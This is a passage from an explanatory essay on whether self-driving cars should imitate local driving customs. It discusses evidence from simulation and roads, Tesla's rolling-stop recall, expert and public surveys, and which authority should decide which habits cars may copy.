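The three methods need different kinds of information, so a builder could combine them. The handbook could supply firm rules, practice on the map could teach the layout, and a small set of recordings could show how residents behave where the handbook and map leave a choice. Those recordings should come mainly from junctions, merges and crossings.

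### Evidence from simulation and from roads

The results for these three methods and Landolfi and Dragan's exit all come from recordings or simulations. The measurements of human drivers come from real roads, but they don't show how well any adapted car fits in with those drivers.

The safety figures also measure different things. NOMAD counts an attempt as a success if the car gets close enough to its goal in time. A car could hit another vehicle and still succeed, because the simulator lets it continue after a collision, so Wang and colleagues report collision rates separately. They describe their results as evidence of an efficient way to adapt a car, not of readiness for deployment. In the data-light study, a car would get a perfect score by matching the time to collision of local drivers, including dangerous ones.

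Companies that put cars on real streets still collect a lot of local driving data. In London, local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles for Waymo, hundreds of times the 87 km in the Chinese sample. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo was preparing for every kind of street, while the data-light study adjusted twelve numbers for highways. But the difference gives some idea of how much of the work of adapting a car the simulated results leave out.

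A little evidence from the road suggests that fitting in affects safety. Huang and colleagues report that other vehicles hit Waymo's test cars in California 13 times in 2015 and 2016, but only 3 times in 2017. Human drivers were largely responsible for these crashes, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the test cars contributed by driving differently from everyone else. Part of the drop occurred because Waymo's cars drove fewer miles in 2017, about 352,000 compared with 636,000 in 2016. With so few crashes, the rest could be due to chance, or to changes in software and routes unrelated to local habits. A better test would run adapted and unadapted cars on the same streets over the same months, with safety drivers in both, and compare how often other drivers hit them, brake hard behind them or honk at them.

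## Which local driving habits a car should copy

A car that can imitate local drivers can also imitate their bad habits. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, which is illegal in most US states, according to Motor Authority. In October 2020, Tesla released software designed to let some of its cars do the same.

### The rolling stop

According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the feature let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). The owner had to have switched the feature on, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to approach below 5.6 miles per hour, have a clear view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it stopped completely.

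Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall the 53,822 cars that might have the software and to disable the rolling stop with a wireless update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But the recall report says that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

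Tesla's conditions ruled out the obviously dangerous cases, but they relied on the car's own detection, so they couldn't rule out a pedestrian the car had failed to detect. A full stop gives the car and the pedestrian a little longer to notice each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car rolled through four junctions a day and missed a pedestrian at one junction in a million. This would happen to a single driver about once in 700 years, but to a fleet of 53,822 cars roughly every five days. Most of these pedestrians would probably be unharmed at such low speeds. Still, the manufacturer has to expect such cases, even though a single driver can reasonably expect never to face one.

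Other drivers didn't need the car to roll through the stop, either. A newcomer that ignores a city's custom for who goes first confuses other drivers, whereas a full stop at an empty junction delays the passengers by a few seconds and perhaps irritates the driver behind.

Fortune (2023) reports that a year after Tesla removed the feature, the regulator pressed the company into recalling 362,758 cars because their driving software could handle junctions incorrectly, including by failing to stop completely, and didn't always follow speed limits.

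### What experts would allow

Not all specialists in automated driving want cars to follow the law strictly. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The paper gives the number of countries as seven, but its participant table lists only four: the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. The sample therefore provides little evidence about what experts in Tokyo or Delhi would consider normal.

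In online interviews, the experts answered open questions about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers broke the answers into separate statements, coded them independently and settled their differences by discussion. They identified thirteen categories of reasons, including legal compliance, fairness, comfort and adaptation to local norms.

The findings on local norms come from only two people. A Dutch social scientist wanted cars to adapt to regional customs about yielding. An American safety consultant wanted them to obey the law even where local drivers routinely ignore it, for example at roundabouts. These views are compatible because they concern different habits. The consultant also thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would be riskier. The consultant would therefore have a car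 copy one illegal habit but not the other, depending on which choice seemed safer.

The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half the car's speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. The researchers asked what would happen next, but some experts also volunteered what should happen. Only one said the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was also the only specialist in law. Several others said it should overtake, because following might disrupt traffic, make the cyclist nervous or frustrate the passenger. Only some of the experts volunteered an opinion, so these answers don't show how the whole group was split. Later in the interview, the researchers asked participants to rank staying behind the cyclist against two ways of overtaking, but left analysing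 those rankings for future work.

A British consultant expected the car to overtake, saying that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. If so, a car that moved between countries might have to behave differently at the same kind of line even if its values and the local customs stayed the same.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. A car must always put safety first. It should obey the law by default. It may depart from the law, within careful limits, when strict compliance would conflict with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is fully maintained.

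Tesla could have defended its rolling stop in those terms, since the car stopped by default and rolled only under narrow conditions to save time. Whether that defence works depends on what "fully maintained" means. If it forbids any increase in risk, it rules out the rolling stop and probably most overtaking across a centre line. If it allows small increases, someone still has to set a limit, because the guidelines don't include one.

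### The complaint of excessive caution

A car can also be too careful. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, reviewed 68 studies and discussed the results informally with ten experts from research, consulting, car manufacturing and government. The experts complained that most current automated cars drive so defensively that they may hold up traffic. They also said the cars struggle with implicit signals, such as a waving hand or a driver slowing to give way, and aren't designed to adjust to different countries' driving norms. These are opinions about automated cars in general, and the interviews didn't measure how much delay the cars cause.

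Some of this caution comes from poor perception. A car that waits because it can't tell that somebody is waving it through isn't protecting anyone. Its builder could fix that by improving what the car can recognise, without teaching it to break a rule.

Dong and colleagues followed up with a survey and kept the answers of 90 people in 29 countries. Most lived in Europe or China, and only one was from the United States. Respondents rated how much a socially compliant car needs each of nine abilities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anticipating other road users' actions had the highest average, at 6.29, and every ability averaged above 4.8. Respondents also judged how feasible it would be to model six of the abilities mathematically, and rated adaptation to local culture and norms the least feasible.

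They expected socially compliant cars to bring only modest benefits, rating the effect at 1.04 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no effect. These ratings are guesses about cars that don't exist yet, but they give little support to the idea that fitting in would greatly speed up traffic.

### Asking the public

A builder might prefer to ask ordinary people how cars should behave. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues described in 2018. Visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable fatal crash, for example the death of a child or of an elderly person.

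Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their answers into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, and stronger in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. This last result is the most relevant to local habits because it suggests that people's tolerance for rule-breaking depends partly on how well the rules work where they live.

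The survey doesn't show that a car should adopt its host country's average answers. Its participants chose to take part and didn't represent their countries' populations. Suryana and colleagues add that critics think cars are unlikely to face such stark choices in routine driving, and that the survey's extreme either-or scenarios limit what it can show about everyday situations. Someone's view on whether a car should kill a child or a pensioner doesn't tell us whether it should creep out of a side road.

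People's answers can also depend on which question they are asked. Dong and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Joo and Kim, whose participants rated cars that minimise total harm as more ethical but had more trust in cars that put their passengers first, and were willing to pay extra for them. A designer who relied only on the ethics ratings would therefore build a different car from one who relied only on trust or willingness to pay.

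Popularity doesn't make a preference fair. If most people in a country would sacrifice the old or the poor, programming a car to copy them would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to program one to follow a custom of refusing rides to a minority. A city could get more useful answers by asking residents, including those who don't drive, which specific habits they would accept from a driverless car. The city would still have to decide which of those habits to allow.

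### Three rules for three habits

A builder could tell the car always to follow the law, to follow local custom unless it is unsafe, or to follow custom only where the law sets no rule. The table shows how a car would treat three habits under each instruction: driving above the limit with the rest of the traffic, accepting an oncoming driver's wave to turn left first, and edging out of a side road. The left turn is the Pittsburgh example, where the law requires the turning driver to wait. The side road is the example from the second city, where no law mentions the custom.

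| Habit | Always follow the law | Follow custom unless unsafe | Follow custom only where the law sets no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding with the flow | Keep to the limit | Speed up only if driving slower is more dangerous | Keep to the limit |
| Turning on a driver's wave | Wait | Turn if nobody else is in the way | Wait |
| Edging out of a side road | No answer, so the car needs a default | Edge out if other drivers can stop comfortably | Edge out |

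Speeding shows how hard it can be to tell whether a custom is safe. Suppose traffic on a highway moves at 55 miles per hour where the limit is 45. A car that keeps to the limit forces others to brake or change lanes, but if it matches their speed, it will crash with about 49% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Which danger is greater depends on the road, and the builder would need crash data to find out.

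The answer also depends on how many cars the builder sells. One car keeping to the speed limit on a wide highway is an obstacle, but if half the cars kept to it, traffic as a whole would be slower. On a road with a single lane in each direction, one such car can set the pace for everybody behind it. A company with a large fleet therefore can't treat the speed of traffic as fixed, since its own cars help determine it.

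The car must first recognise the wave, and Dong and colleagues' experts doubt that most current cars can. Even when the wave is clear, the driver gives up only their own priority. A cyclist coming up beside that driver's car hasn't agreed to wait, so the turning car has to check for everyone who might cross its path. If it obeys the law and waits, the two drivers lose a few seconds and somebody may honk, which seems tolerable. In a narrow street where the law gives neither driver priority, the car can accept a wave under any of the rules.

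Edging out works by getting other drivers to slow down, so its safety depends largely on their speed. A driver on the main road who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 16 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 69 metres from 50 km/h. The car could reasonably edge into a slow, dense queue but should wait for a proper gap on a fast road. It shouldn't edge through people on a pedestrian crossing, because they would be the ones injured if it misjudged.

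Some may dispute that the law sets no rule at this junction. If the traffic code includes a general duty to drive carefully, a court could decide that forcing another driver to brake breaches that duty. The builder would need local legal advice as well as recordings of local driving.

For a newcomer, following custom only where the law sets no rule looks like the best default of the three. It gets the car out of the side road, which obeying the law alone doesn't, and it doesn't let a company decide which laws matter. The builder would still need an exception for emergencies, such as swerving across a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. The car will also sometimes annoy people by keeping to a speed limit or waiting at a red light. It should learn to predict the habits it doesn't copy, since other drivers will still expect them.

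### How human drivers adapt

Any such rule changes the situation it was designed for, because human drivers learn what to expect from the cars. Dong and colleagues suggest, for example, that drivers may exploit a cautious car by driving more aggressively around it, though they don't measure how often this happens. They add that developers of automated driving seldom account for such changes, in either the short or the long term.

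Human drivers could plausibly exploit a car that always yields. Suppose a driver who pushes in front of another car saves 3 seconds if it yields, and loses 10 seconds if it doesn't, because the driver has to brake and drop back. If human drivers yield 60% of the time, a driver who pushes in front of one loses 2.2 seconds on average, but one who pushes in front of a car that always yields saves 3 seconds every time.

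The tipping point is a yielding rate of about 77%. If people can't tell automated cars from ordinary ones, and the automated cars always yield, pushing in starts to pay once they make up about 42% of traffic. If people can recognise them, it pays from the day the first one arrives. (The times are invented, but a car that always yields will invite this behaviour whenever pushing in saves any time at all.)

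This complicates one of the remedies Dong and colleagues propose, fitting cars with external lights or displays that show what they are about to do. A display could show a pedestrian that it is safe to cross, but it would also help an impatient driver identify a car that will give way.

Dong and colleagues want automated cars to adjust in return, and their survey respondents ranked this first among four long-term priorities. A car can't credibly threaten to crash and shouldn't try, but when it has right of way it can keep a steady speed and avoid stopping early for drivers who still have time to wait. Drivers would then gain less from exploiting the car, and it would be no less lawful.

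The adjustment could also make both cars and drivers increasingly aggressive, if cars learn to be firm from drivers who push in and those drivers respond by pushing harder. Dong and colleagues propose a framework with a separate safety module that keeps every action within fixed limits. Such limits could stop a car that learns from gradually shortening the gaps it leaves. The builder should also be careful with new recordings. Once cautious cars are common, recordings made near them will show how people treat cautious cars, which may differ from how they treat each other.

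### Who has the authority to decide

Tesla designed the rolling-stop feature, and owners chose whether to switch it on. People crossing the road had no say until the regulator stepped in, 15 months after the release. Tesla kept the feature until it met the regulator, though it describes its recall decision as voluntary and *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* calls the recall proactive.

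Regulators have more influence before a company starts a service, as in Japan. Waymo began collecting data in Tokyo in 2025 with human-driven cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo, Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027*. It has since begun autonomous tests, and News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that drivers from Nihon Kotsu, a local taxi company, ride in the test cars. Waymo and its partners plan to open a driverless service in 2027 with a small fleet that would grow to about 100 cars. They still need permission, and The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* reports that Japan currently requires a human in the driver's seat however automated the car is.

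Public accounts of the Tokyo project describe the roads better than the local driving habits. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, mentions driving on the left and streets much narrower than American ones. Tokyo Weekender's *Tokyo Could See Fully Driverless Robotaxis by 2027* reports that the partners have been adapting Waymo's technology during the tests, but doesn't identify any custom the cars now follow. The vehicles may also change, since Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, reports that the companies will start testing Toyota's bZ4X there next year. Residents can't learn from these reports whether the cars will respond to a wave or keep to the speed limit.

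Uber and Wayve opened a robotaxi service in London in September 2026, with a person in each car ready to intervene (BNN Bloomberg, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Waymo is preparing its own, and the Chinese company Baidu plans to offer rides in Britain through the Lyft app (Hürriyet Daily News, *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*). Cars running American, British and Chinese software may therefore soon share the same roads. Driverless cars will have to pass tests showing that they are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers before they are allowed on British roads.

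That standard answers part of the question. It refers to a careful driver rather than an average one, so a company couldn't defend speeding merely by showing that most Londoners do it. It helps less with a wave or a side road, because careful drivers disagree about those. Suryana and colleagues point out a similar gap in United Nations guidelines that compare automated cars with a "competent and careful" driver. The guidelines cover situations such as a car cutting in or braking suddenly, where everybody benefits if the automated car reacts well, but not routine conflicts in which what is convenient for one person is inconvenient for another.

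Who decides whether a car copies a habit should depend on who bears the risk. Passengers can reasonably choose a smoother ride or a slower route, but they shouldn't be able to choose a rolling stop, because most of the danger falls on people outside the car. If a habit breaks the law, cars should copy it only after a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, has publicly approved it. Suryana and colleagues make a similar recommendation, urging policymakers to consider giving cars some flexibility within regulated bounds.

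Customs that the law doesn't cover are harder to assign, since no official created them. The company could publish the ones its cars follow, and the city could object after hearing from residents. Records of what the cars do would help. One of the experts in Suryana et al. wanted cars to log red-light violations, and a company could log every departure from the traffic code in the same way.

A public decision would also keep companies from adopting different policies. If one company's cars accepted the Pittsburgh left and another's refused it, a driver facing a robotaxi at a green light would have to recognise the brand to know who was going first. Pennsylvania could legalise the turn or require every automated car to wait, and either would be easier for drivers than a mixture.
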